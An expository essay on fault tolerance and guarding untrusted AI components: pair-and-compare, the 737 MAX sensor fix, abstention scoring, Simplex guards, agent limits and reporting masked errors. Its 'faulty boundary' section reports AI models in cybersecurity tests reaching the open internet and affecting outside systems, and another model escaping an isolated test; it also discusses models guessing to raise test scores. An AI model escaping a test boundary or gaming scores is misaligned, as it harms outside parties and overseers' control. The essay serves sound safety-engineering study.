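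Suppose each unit in a pair works for a whole mission with probability R, and the two fail independently. Both work with probability R², which is about 0.998 for R = 0.999, so the pair stops on roughly one mission in 500, twice as often as a single unit would fail. The pair gives a wrong output only if both units fail and produce the same wrong value, which has a probability of at most (1 − R)², or one in a million. Three such units with a voter fail on only about three missions in a million. The pair protects well against wrong output, but it interrupts service far more often than the triple and needs a spare pair or some other fallback.

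The comparator can also fail, so Schneider's design replicates it. To tolerate one faulty processor, two processors run the program and three others each keep a copy of its stable storage. When the program writes a result, each storage processor compares the requests from the two program processors. If the requests match, it stores the value. If they differ, or if one is missing, it signals both program processors to halt and records the failure where other machines can read it. The comparison happens at the write because an error cannot reach other machines before then. If one storage processor is faulty, the other two outvote it, which masks the comparator's error so that the design can still stop on errors in the program.

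This arrangement can use fewer processors than voting on everything. For a job that needs ten processors, voting in threes takes 30. Schneider's design takes 25, made up of 11 pairs, one of them spare, and three storage processors, provided that those three can handle the storage for all 11 pairs. However, each halt takes a healthy processor out of service along with the faulty one, at least until the healthy one passes a diagnostic test. Moving the work to another pair also takes time, and Schneider accepts that this delay may rule out the design where deadlines are tight.

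A comparator catches an error only when the outputs it compares differ. Like a voter, it misses a bug that two copies of a program share, and it would have missed most of the wrong answers in Ku's law school tests, because those answers were typically the same in every sample.

### The redesigned MCAS

Engineers added a comparison to the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushes its nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, becomes too high. According to the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing added MCAS so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s despite the different size and position of its engines. Lion Air flight 610 crashed about 12 minutes after take-off on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302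 crashed about six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but the original MCAS used only one at a time, so it could not catch a wrong reading by comparing the two. According to a Senate Commerce Committee account of the FAA's findings, wrong data from a single sensor activated MCAS in the accidents, and the design allowed this to happen repeatedly.

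The new software compares both sensors and does not activate MCAS if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps retracted, according to Boeing's *737 MAX software updates*. The FAA made the software mandatory in November 2020. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* summarises the required changes, which also include a cockpit alert that tells pilots when the sensors disagree, so the system reports the error as well as stopping.

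This is a looser form of pair-and-compare. Two computers with identical inputs should agree exactly, but two sensors in different places on an aircraft rarely do, so the designers had to choose a tolerance that balanced needless MCAS shutdowns against missed sensor errors. Two sensors stuck at similar wrong angles would pass at any setting. The software cannot determine which of two disagreeing sensors is right, but it does not need to, because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. Stopping a function that the aircraft could not do without could itself cause an accident. The comparison was only part of the repair, as the FAA listed the repeated commands and the crew's ability to recognise and respond to the problem as separate safety issues.

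### Abstention

An AI model's equivalent of a clean stop is *abstention*, which means declining to answer or act when a result cannot be trusted. The model can reply that it does not know, or the harness can withhold any answer whose confidence score is below a threshold and pass the question to a person.

*Risk* is the share of given answers that are wrong, and *coverage* is the share of questions that receive an answer. "Answer coverage" is a clearer name here because reliability engineers also use "coverage" for the probability that a protective mechanism works once an error has occurred.

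For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions and attaches a confidence to each answer. It is 95% confident about 40 of them, 80% about 30, 60% about 20 and 30% about the last 10. Suppose too that these confidences are accurate, so that it gets 38, 24, 12 and 3 right in the four groups. Raising the threshold has these effects:

| Minimum confidence to answer | Answer coverage | Wrong answers given | Risk | Right answers withheld |
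|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23 | 23% | 0 |
| 50% | 90% | 16 | 18% | 3 |
| 70% | 70% | 8 | 11% | 15 |
| 90% | 40% | 2 | 5% | 39 |

The last increase in the confidence threshold, from 70% to 90%, prevents six wrong answers and withholds 24 more right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −c, then an answer with probability p of being right is worth p − c(1 − p) on average. This is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). The model should therefore answer whenever its confidence is above 50% if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, but only above 90% if an error does nine times as much harm.

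### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual ways of training and scoring models discourage them from abstaining. They make a separate argument for each of the two main stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that some errors are likely even if all of that text is true. They consider a test in which the model must sort an equal mix of valid statements and plausible errors. A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement, and the likely ones can be counted as valid. A model that rarely generated errors would score well, so if the statements are hard to tell apart, the model must also generate errors, at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate on the test. Facts with no pattern behind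 them, such as strangers' birthdays, are especially hard. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will answer at least about 20% of birthday questions incorrectly.

This result applies to models that answer. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no such errors, so the second part of the argument concerns why later training does not teach models to say this more often. Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored. Most of the prominent tests they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Developers who select and train models for high scores on such tests therefore favour models that guess.

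On the 100 questions above, with one point per right answer and no penalty for wrong ones, the model scores 77 if it always answers and 74, 62 and 38 at the three thresholds, so any abstention lowers its score. If each wrong answer loses three points, the scores become 8, 26, 38 and 32, and the 70% threshold is best. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state such a penalty in their instructions. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, a test should deduct t/(1 − t) points per wrong answer, which follows from the cost rule above and equals three points for t = 75%.

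The simple arithmetic behind the point about scoring is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the guessing in current models comes from scoring, because developers also train models on other signals, such as people's ratings of answers. A penalty also works only to the extent that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 95% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, it will still give them under a three-point penalty and lose points on average.

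## The case for limiting an untrusted AI component from outside

A model that is confident in a wrong answer will not stop or abstain. Some engineers conclude that safety should not depend on the learned component at all, because it will sometimes err in ways that nobody foresaw. They surround it with simpler parts that they can check thoroughly and that limit what a wrong output can do.

### Guarding the component or improving it

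In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with a trustworthiness perspective, in which developers try to make the AI component itself reliable through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination. Designs fall on a spectrum between the two, depending on how much of the safety argument relies on the AI.

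Bloomfield and Rushby's case for guarding starts from the limits of testing. A commercial aircraft must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of surviving another n. Supporting the aircraft figure by testing alone would therefore take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Engineers avoid this for conventional software by also examining the design. If they are 95% confident that a program contains no faults, n hours of testing without failure support a prediction of about 10n more. But that confidence comes from understanding how the program works, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for learned components.

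There are good reasons to work on the component instead. A guard protects only against hazards that somebody listed. San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, which a guard against collisions would not have prevented. Simple guards also tend to act late and abruptly, whereas a car with good perception can recognise a pedestrian early and slow down gently. For some hazards, the guard would itself need AI. For example, a guard against racial bias in a language model's decisions may have to infer people's race from other data. Many applications also do not need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing could be enough where errors do not threaten lives, but they say that typical AI benchmarks are not statistically valid.

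These are strong reasons to improve the component, since the guard would then have fewer errors to catch, but weaker reasons to rely on it where a single error could kill someone. Even with a better model, there is still no evidence that its worst errors are rare enough.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

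*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with a sorting program. Suppose programmers have proved a slow program correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. They run the fast program in isolation and let it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A checker reads through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. Because the fast program can only rearrange items, it also cannot make the copied-name error that the recovery block's simple test would miss.

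A machine in motion is harder, because often nobody can say whether a particular command is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether the machine would still be recoverable after carrying it out:

1. A capable controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor estimates the state that the command would lead to.
3. If a simple, verified controller could still recover from that state, the machine carries out the command, even if it is a poor one.
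4. If not, the simple controller takes over.
5. The capable controller gets control back once the machine is well inside the safe region.

The simple controller only has to keep the system safe, not do everything the capable one does, so engineers can hope to verify it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this limited role as fundamental. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is complex and gives optimised control. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older laws can handle.

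The design works only if faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switch. The simple part must also run on time and work despite every fault the designers have allowed for.

### When the monitor has to act

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller applies full braking, which slows the vehicle at 6 m/s². Sensing, computing and applying the brakes take 0.5 seconds in total, so the vehicle covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before it starts to slow down. It then covers 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m while braking. It needs 43.3 m to stop, so the monitor must act before the gap falls below that.

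If the monitor waits until the gap is 40 m, braking is still the best response, but the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. The monitor must therefore switch while the learned controller's behaviour may still look reasonable. Some of its interventions will be unnecessary, because the learned controller might have braked a moment later.

The calculation also depends on the assumed braking rate. On a wet road where the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 76.7 m to stop, and a monitor set for a dry road would act 33 m too late. Kroll and Berzins (2022) warn in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that even a proof that all behaviour within certain bounds is safe rests on assumptions that are hard to validate.

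The same formula can set a speed limit. If the sensors can reliably detect an obstacle only within 30 m, the vehicle must stay below about 16 m/s, however good its learned controller is.

### Guarded neural networks in practice

*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) reports that researchers have adapted Simplex to neural controllers and to groups of machines that each have their own guard. For *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built Simplex around neural networks on two physical machines.

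One was a motorised arm that balances a pendulum upright. The researchers estimated the set of positions and speeds from which a simple controller could rebalance the pendulum. They defined an instability index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of this set. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checked the index and whether the network's output had arrived on time. The simple controller took over if the index reached 1, and the network got control back only when it fell below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevented rapid switching. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability and the simple controller recovered it.

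To fully guarantee safety, the monitor would have had to predict the next state, because one bad command could move the pendulum from inside the safe set to a point beyond recovery. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of the safe set was cautious. They never saw such a failure, but their experiment doesn't prove that one can't happen.

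The other machine was a rover that drove itself along a 20-metre corridor course. As the rover neared a wall or obstacle, the guard capped its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stopped it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the caps slowed the rover where necessary and it finished the course. The network and the guard ran in separate virtual machines on one computer, and only the guard's virtual machine could command the motors. This separation made the design considerably more complex. The researchers also had to keep the safety zones at the rover's sides small, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

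Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured the cost of needless stops in a driving simulator. Sha is one of the paper's authors. They made a learned driving system miss a parked obstacle by replaying commands that it had given on an empty road. The basic guard found obstacles by a geometric calculation on data from the lidar, a laser distance sensor, and braked to a full stop. A second version also used the learned system's lane detection. It braked for obstacles in the vehicle's own lane but only eased off the accelerator for those in the next lane. Each design had ten runs per scenario:

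| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Basic guard | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Guard using lane detection | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The basic guard prevented every collision but made the vehicle nearly useless near a harmless obstacle. Letting the guard use lane information restored most of the lost usefulness, but broke a traditional rule that a guard should use nothing from the component it guards. Bansal and colleagues prove that this new guard still protects against a missed obstacle as long as lane detection is correct. If obstacle and lane detection both fail, it protects less than the basic guard. They treat the two as independent in the proof, but in the system they tested, one network produced both from the same sensor data, so a bad image could plausibly cause errors in both. They also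 assumed working sensors and stationary obstacles.

A guard can also avoid a stop by giving the learned system the obstacle's location. In a separate simulation, the guard passed the location to the route planner and braked only if the planner failed to find a safe path. The vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs.

### The aviation standard

Aviation engineers call this approach *run-time assurance*. The standards body ASTM first published a standard for it, F3269, in 2017, with unmanned aircraft in mind. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers it as an alternative to proving during design that a complex function is safe.

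In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning of the group that drafted the standard's revision. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet the level of assurance required for the job done by the complex function, such as an AI component. If an error in that job could destroy the aircraft, all three need the highest level, while the complex function itself can stay uncertified. For every condition in which the complex function may operate, the designer must provide a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing for some condition, the designer must build it or forbid the complex function from operating in that condition.

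One of the group's examples is a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center. If the drone crosses a set boundary, the guard ends the flight to keep it from reaching a populated area. In another example, a conventional recovery function backs up a machine-learning autopilot, and the human pilot backs up the recovery function.

The standard also lets manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This is very attractive for AI components, which developers revise often. However, this approach assumes that the guard will handle the new version as well as it handled the old one.

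### Limits on software agents

The designers of an agent that issues refunds for an online shop can ask how much damage it could do before anyone could recover. They can limit that damage in several ways, all of which depend on enforcement outside the model. For example, a payment service can reject refunds over $50. An instruction in the prompt setting the same limit would rely on the model, which may err, to follow it.

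*Narrow permissions* give the agent only the access it needs for its task. The refund agent can read orders and issue refunds, but its login does not allow it to change prices or delete customer records. A *separate workspace* keeps the agent's intermediate work away from everything else. For example, a coding agent can edit a copy of a project on a machine with no network connection, so a bad edit damages only the copy.

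*Spending and rate limits* cap how much an agent can lose. If each refund is at most $50 and the agent can issue 20 an hour, it can lose at most $1,000 an hour, or $4,000 between reviews if staff check the refunds every four hours. This limit holds even if nobody predicted how the agent would go wrong.

*Staged and reversible actions* give people time to step in. The shop might hold each refund for six hours before the money moves. As in the braking calculation, an action has to stay reversible for longer than it takes to notice an error and respond. If reviews happen every four hours and cancelling a payment takes up to an hour, the hold must last more than five hours, so six is enough. The harness can save an email as a draft until a check is complete. A team can release an agent's code to 1% of users first and keep the old version ready.

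A *circuit breaker* stops calls to a service that keeps failing. It counts failed calls and, after perhaps five in a minute, rejects further calls immediately. After a pause it lets one trial call through and restores normal service if that call succeeds. This prevents an agent from flooding a broken payment system with retries. A breaker can also limit the agent itself, for example by suspending refunds when they reach three times their usual rate.

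*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to agents that manage cloud systems. An agent proposes a change, and a gate checks the proposal before anything runs. The gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, so no change can skip the check. But the judgement about whether a change makes sense is probabilistic, so an approved change can still be wrong.

### A faulty boundary

Limits help only if they are in force. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cybersecurity tests of its Claude models. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet, and the effects reached outside organisations. One partner had built all four tests, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) places the misconfiguration inside a third party's test environment.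 According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company attributed it to a misunderstanding with the partner.

As is standard in tests of this kind, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models. That made isolation much more important, but it was missing.

No alarm went off when the boundary failed. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. It began the review because OpenAI had reported that its own models had escaped an isolated test. The fourth case dated from January but came to light only in August, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The wider scan, of 481 million transcripts, found no other case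 as severe.

The open connection was a latent fault, and in the January case it took about seven months to find. A harness can check for this fault by trying to reach an outside address before each test and not starting the test if the attempt succeeds. Designers who trust a boundary instead of the model need evidence that the boundary works, just as they would need it to trust the model.

### What a guard can miss

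A guard may share its sensors with the component it guards. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, the guard's software reduced the lidar data to three distances, which both the monitor and the network used. If the lidar had missed a glass door, both would have missed it. The problem is manageable for a drone that only has to stay inside a boundary, because a conventional navigation system can supply its position. A self-driving car's guard has to find people and other vehicles, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this is hard to do well without AI. If the guard instead relies on the main system's picture of the road, it will miss any pedestrian missing from that picture, even if its code has been verified.

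One example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, so it never predicted her path correctly. A guard that relied on the same tracking would have had little useful information.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layers of protection like those of a nuclear power station, where a limitation system acts to keep the plant within safe bounds before an emergency shutdown is needed. In a car, a second AI system with its own perception could handle most dangerous situations, and a simple emergency brake could handle the rest. Designers can also make the task easier, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own track so that it does not need to recognise cyclists.

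Many tasks have no safe region that a monitor could check. Engineers can define a collision and calculate how to avoid it, but they have no comparable way to calculate whether a summary of a contract leaves out the clause that matters. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that independent tools can test some AI output, such as plans, schedules and software, regardless of how the AI produced it. For advice, summaries and most judgements about people, outside limits can restrict the consequences of errors but can't prevent them. For example, all 20 of the refund agent's hourly refunds could be within its limits and still be undeserved. This is probably the most serious objection to relying on outside limits for language models, because so much of their work consists of such tasks.

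A good guard can also hide a bad controller. Suppose a guard fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and the main controller needs it once in 1,000 hours. An accident then happens about once in 10 million hours. If an update makes the controller need the guard every 10 hours, the accident rate rises a hundredfold, to one in 100,000 hours. A test fleet that drives for 10,000 hours would probably have no accidents with either version. But the guard would take over about 10 times with the old version and 1,000 times with the new one, so anyone who counted the takeovers would see the change.

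Bloomfield and Rushby recommend also counting smaller lapses, as *safety performance indicators*. For example, a car might have to stay at least one metre from pedestrians. Frequent violations by one car suggest a dirty or faulty sensor, while frequent violations across the fleet suggest a problem with the design or its safety case. The rover shows why such counts matter. An operator had to acknowledge each safety stop before the network could drive again, but the speed caps needed no acknowledgement. During the simulated attack, the caps repeatedly corrected the network without triggering a stop, so someone who watched only whether the rover finished would have seen a normal run.

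## The case for masking errors only when each one is reported

Counting a guard's interventions applies a more general rule that a system may correct its own errors if it reports every correction. Engineers who favour this rule want masking to keep the service running, but they also want somebody to learn that a part has failed.

### Protection that disappears unseen

Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking alone hides a loss of redundancy, which may grow until it is fatal. For this reason, they say, practical designs usually combine masking with error detection.

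Saltzer and Kaashoek's design rule is that a fault-tolerant module should always have some way to report that it has masked an error. Ordinary testing cannot replace these reports, because a memory module that keeps correcting the same stuck bit still returns the right data. Saltzer and Kaashoek also want designers to keep checking the logs of masked errors once a system is in service, and to revise their estimates of its faults accordingly.

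Some circuits that mask errors cannot report them. A diode lets current through in one direction only. It can fail *short*, so that it conducts both ways, or *open*, so that it does not conduct at all. In the 1950s Claude Shannon and Edward Moore developed an arrangement of four components, originally for telephone relays, that survives both kinds of failure. With diodes, it consists of two wires joined at both ends, each with two diodes in a row. If one diode fails short, the other diode on its wire still blocks the reverse current. If one fails open, the other wire still carries the forward current. The four therefore behave like one good diode after any single failure and after many double failures.

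A circuit with one shorted diode looks much like a new one from the outside. A new circuit can survive any single failure, but the damaged one will stop blocking reverse current if the shorted diode's neighbour also shorts. Saltzer and Kaashoek call this a serious problem because nobody can easily find out how much protection remains. A voter does not have this weakness because it already compares the units' outputs.

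Error reports help only if someone records them. In the early 1970s, designers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center built a computer called MAXC with a new memory chip of unknown reliability, so they added a code that could correct one wrong bit per word. No memory errors appeared in the reports. Reassured, the designers gave their next machine, the Alto, error detection but no error correction. The Alto ran well for months, then began to report frequent memory errors when a new text editor arrived, because certain bit patterns caused errors in the chips.

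The designers then re-examined MAXC. Its circuits could signal when they corrected an error, but the software ignored those signals and logged only the errors that the circuits could not correct. Once the software logged both, the designers found that MAXC's chips had also been failing occasionally. The circuits had masked these failures successfully, but the missing log still led to a bad decision about a different machine.

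### How much a report is worth

A similar calculation to the one for mirrored discs applies to the voted triple. Suppose each unit lasts M hours on average, and an average of R hours pass between a unit's failure and its repair. R includes the time taken to discover the failure. Suppose also that units fail independently and that failures and repairs are memoryless, meaning the chance of a failure or a completed repair in the next hour does not depend on how long the unit has already run or waited.

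With three units running, the first failure comes after M/3 hours on average. Then either the repair finishes or a second unit fails, which ends the triple's life. The second failure comes before the repair with probability 2R/(M + 2R), so the triple goes through (M + 2R)/(2R) such rounds on average. Each round consists of M/3 hours with three units and, on average, MR/(M + 2R) hours with two. Multiplying the number of rounds by their length gives a mean life of

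5M/6 + M²/(6R) hours.

Saltzer and Kaashoek give only the M²/(6R) term, which is close enough when repairs are fast. For their aircraft engines, with M = 6,000 hours and a fanciful mechanic who replaces engines in flight, the results are:

| Who learns of the failure | Mean time from failure to repair | Mean life of the triple |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanic, at once | 1 hour | 6 million hours |
| A mechanic, after 250 hours on average | 251 hours | 28,900 hours |
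| A mechanic, after 5,999 hours on average | 6,000 hours | 6,000 hours |
| Nobody | No repair | 5,000 hours |

The repair takes one hour in each of the first three rows, so the differences in mean life come entirely from how soon somebody learns of the failure. Halving the repair time in the second row would add only about 48 hours to the mean life. The third row is the break-even point. Setting the formula equal to M gives R = M, so a triple outlasts a single unit on average only if its failed units return to service within one unit lifetime.

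The estimate of 6 million hours is too high for any real machine, because units share some causes of failure and people make mistakes during repairs. But even if a shared cause disabled all three units once every 100,000 hours on average, immediate reporting would raise the mean life from about 4,800 hours to about 98,000.

The same thing can happen in a vote among three language models. If an update makes one of them much worse at reading invoices, customers see no change, but the next error by either of the others can produce a wrong result or a deadlock. Unless somebody counts how often the worse model is outvoted, nobody has a reason to replace it.

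### Operators and quiet corrections

Reports also matter to people who have to take over when automatic correction reaches its limit. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argues that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against the changes that would have revealed it. Suppose a tank springs a leak and its controller opens the inlet valve further to hold the level steady. The level gauge stays normal while the leak grows. The level starts to fall only once the valve is fully open, so the operator sees the first sign of trouble when the controller can no longer compensate.

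Bainbridge answers that the automatic system should also watch for unusual movement in variables such as the valve position in this example. She adds that automatic systems should "fail obviously". Gradual deterioration makes failures harder to notice, so she advises against copying it in computers, even though it is often considered a strength of human performance.

The operator in this example would also be badly prepared to take over. People who control a plant by hand keep an up-to-date mental picture of it, and Bainbridge mentions that some come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build one. Someone who has watched a steady gauge has no such picture and must act on very little information. Manual control skills also fade without use. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the greatest spending on operator training.

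Telling operators to watch more carefully doesn't help much. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. A common remedy is to make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blames a lack of feedback for problems that other writers attribute to too much automation. In an incident report from 1987, an airliner was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot turned the control wheel to keep the unbalanced aircraft level. The crew discovered the leak because the second officer noticed an odd reading on a fuel gauge. Two years earlier, the autopilot on a China Airlines 747 compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could, and the aircraft went into a dive.

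Norman then imagines that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would have made the same corrections, but would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The captain delegates the flying in both cases, but the autopilot did not report its corrections, so automation alone cannot explain why the crew learned of the problem so late.

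The autopilot moved the real control wheel, which anyone in the cockpit could see, but nothing drew attention to it. Norman does not think it is enough for information to be available. He suspects that designers leave out better feedback because the automation can do its job, such as keeping the aircraft level, without it.

Norman concedes that the remedy is difficult in general. Any competent programmer could add an alert for a growing wheel correction, but nobody in 1989 knew how to build a system that would recognise an unforeseen anomaly and mention it without irritating the crew. Language models have probably made such remarks easier to phrase. Deciding which anomalies to mention is still hard, and a model that comments on everything would soon be as irritating as the systems Norman criticised.

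### Rules on latent faults

Safety rules for cars and aircraft already limit how long a fault may stay hidden. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, does this with a *latent-fault metric*. The metric excludes hardware faults that could defeat a safety goal on their own. It is the share of the remaining fault rate that comes from faults that are detected by a safety mechanism, noticed by the driver, or harmless. If the remaining faults occur 990 times per billion hours and 99 of those would stay latent, the metric is 1 − 99/990 = 90%, which just meets the standard's target for the most safety-critical functions.

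The metric covers only random hardware faults. If a neural network misreads a road sign while running on a chip with no faults, the score does not change, so a car can have an excellent score and still hide the kind of errors that AI introduces.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised 14 CFR 25.1309, the relevant US regulation for large aircraft, effective 26 September 2024. The FAA explained that weak design standards for latent failures had contributed to accidents and other incidents. Its earlier rules could allow a design in which an undetected failure followed by just one more failure would cause a catastrophe.

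The revised rule concerns *significant latent failures*, which are undetected failures that would be hazardous or catastrophic in combination with one or more other specific failures or events. The manufacturer must eliminate them as far as practical and otherwise minimise the time that they stay hidden. The rule is stricter where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay latent for more than one flight. The manufacturer then has to show all of the following:

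- Adding further fault tolerance is impractical.
- With any one latent failure already present, the remaining chance of catastrophe is "remote", which roughly means that it may happen several times across many aircraft but not to every one.
- The probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

Suppose a backup pump is the only protection if the main pump fails, and it fails unnoticed once in 100,000 hours on average. After T hours without a check, the chance that the backup has failed is about T/100,000. To stay within the limit of 1/1,000, mechanics must check it at least every 100 hours. If a second hidden failure with the same rate could also combine with the main pump's failure, the two probabilities add, so mechanics must check for both at least every 50 hours.

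The FAA's rule is narrower than Saltzer and Kaashoek's because it allows a scheduled inspection instead of an immediate report. The FAA had proposed to apply the 1/1,000 limit to nearly all significant latent failures. It dropped the proposal after the avionics maker Garmin objected that the limit would apply no matter how many further failures an accident required. Under the final rule, manufacturers also don't have to minimise a latent failure if the system would still meet the main safety requirements with that failure present. A manufacturer can therefore avoid some reporting by building in more protection.

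The EU's AI Act is much less specific and accepts both masking errors and stopping the system. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults (European Commission, *Article 15*). It names redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. Recital 75, which explains the law's purpose but is not binding, also mentions mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when anomalies appear (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 75*).

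Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. Neither article expressly requires a system to report the errors it masks. A regulator could reasonably argue that a rising number of corrected errors is the kind of event Article 12 is meant to cover, but a provider could comply with a fairly literal reading by logging only final outputs and visible failures, much as MAXC did.

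Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain both articles (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). For AI in machinery, the EU will instead write the high-risk requirements into its machinery regulation, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

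### Too many reports

A system that reported every correction could easily be worse than one that reported none. If a data centre had 1,000 memory modules, and each corrected two errors a day from passing disturbances, an alert for every correction would mean 2,000 alerts a day, or one every 43 seconds. Nearly all of them would need no action from the operator. Bainbridge warns that too many flashing red lights confuse operators, and Norman gives the overuse of alarms as a good example of how not to inform people.

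A system can report every masked error without interrupting someone each time, by recording them all and alerting a person only when the record shows something unusual.

The simplest way to do this is to set an *error-rate threshold*. Suppose an alert goes out only when a module corrects ten or more errors in one day. If errors occur at random, a healthy module reaches ten about once in 21,500 days, so the 1,000 modules together cause about one false alarm every three weeks. A module with a stuck bit may correct it thousands of times a day, so it would cross the threshold almost immediately.

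Slow deterioration is harder to catch with a daily threshold. If one module's rate doubles from two errors a day to four, it will take about four months on average to have a day with ten. A *trend alarm* tracks change over a longer period. A healthy module corrects about 60 errors in 30 days, and the deteriorating one about 120. An alarm set at 90 errors in 30 days would almost certainly catch the deteriorating module in the first month. The whole data centre would have about one false alarm every five months, which is fewer than with the daily threshold.

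Trend alarms can also give people more time when a controller is compensating for a growing problem. Suppose an autopilot can turn the control wheel by up to 20 degrees, and a fuel leak makes it add half a degree every minute. The autopilot reaches its limit after 40 minutes. An alarm at 18 degrees leaves the crew four minutes to act. An alarm after ten minutes of steady increase leaves them 30, and is close to the remark Norman wanted from the autopilot. The new US rules require only the first kind, an alert when the primary flight controls are near their limit. A trend alarm will sometimes go off for a harmless reason, such as a steady change in the wind, so designers would probably want a quiet message instead of a siren.

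Reports can also go to different people. Operators need to know what they must act on now, while maintainers need the full record to find parts that are wearing out. The FAA rule divides reporting in roughly this way, requiring systems to alert the crew to unsafe conditions in time for them to respond and manufacturers to set mandatory maintenance tasks that find hidden failures before they combine with others. For system failures that reduce the margin between the aircraft's strength and the loads on it, a companion rule requires an indication to the crew if the margin falls below a factor of 1.25.

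An agent's harness can divide its reports in the same way. It can log every retry, every switch to a backup model and every vote that was not unanimous, and alert the engineer on duty when one of these becomes more common. The user needs to hear only what could change a decision, for example that five samples split three to two on whether a contract allows early termination. Errors that a model corrects in its own reasoning are more like those in the four-diode circuit, because the harness may receive only the finished answer and have no corrections to count.

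### When no reports arrive

An empty log can mean that there were no errors or that the reporting is broken. In 1975 the designers at Xerox, wary after their experience with the Alto, put error correction back into the Alto's successor. The error correction rarely corrected anything, so they concluded that the new chips were very good. About two years later, somebody discovered that neither correction nor detection had ever worked in one quarter of each memory card. Saltzer and Kaashoek conclude that a system's fault-tolerance features are harder to test than they look.

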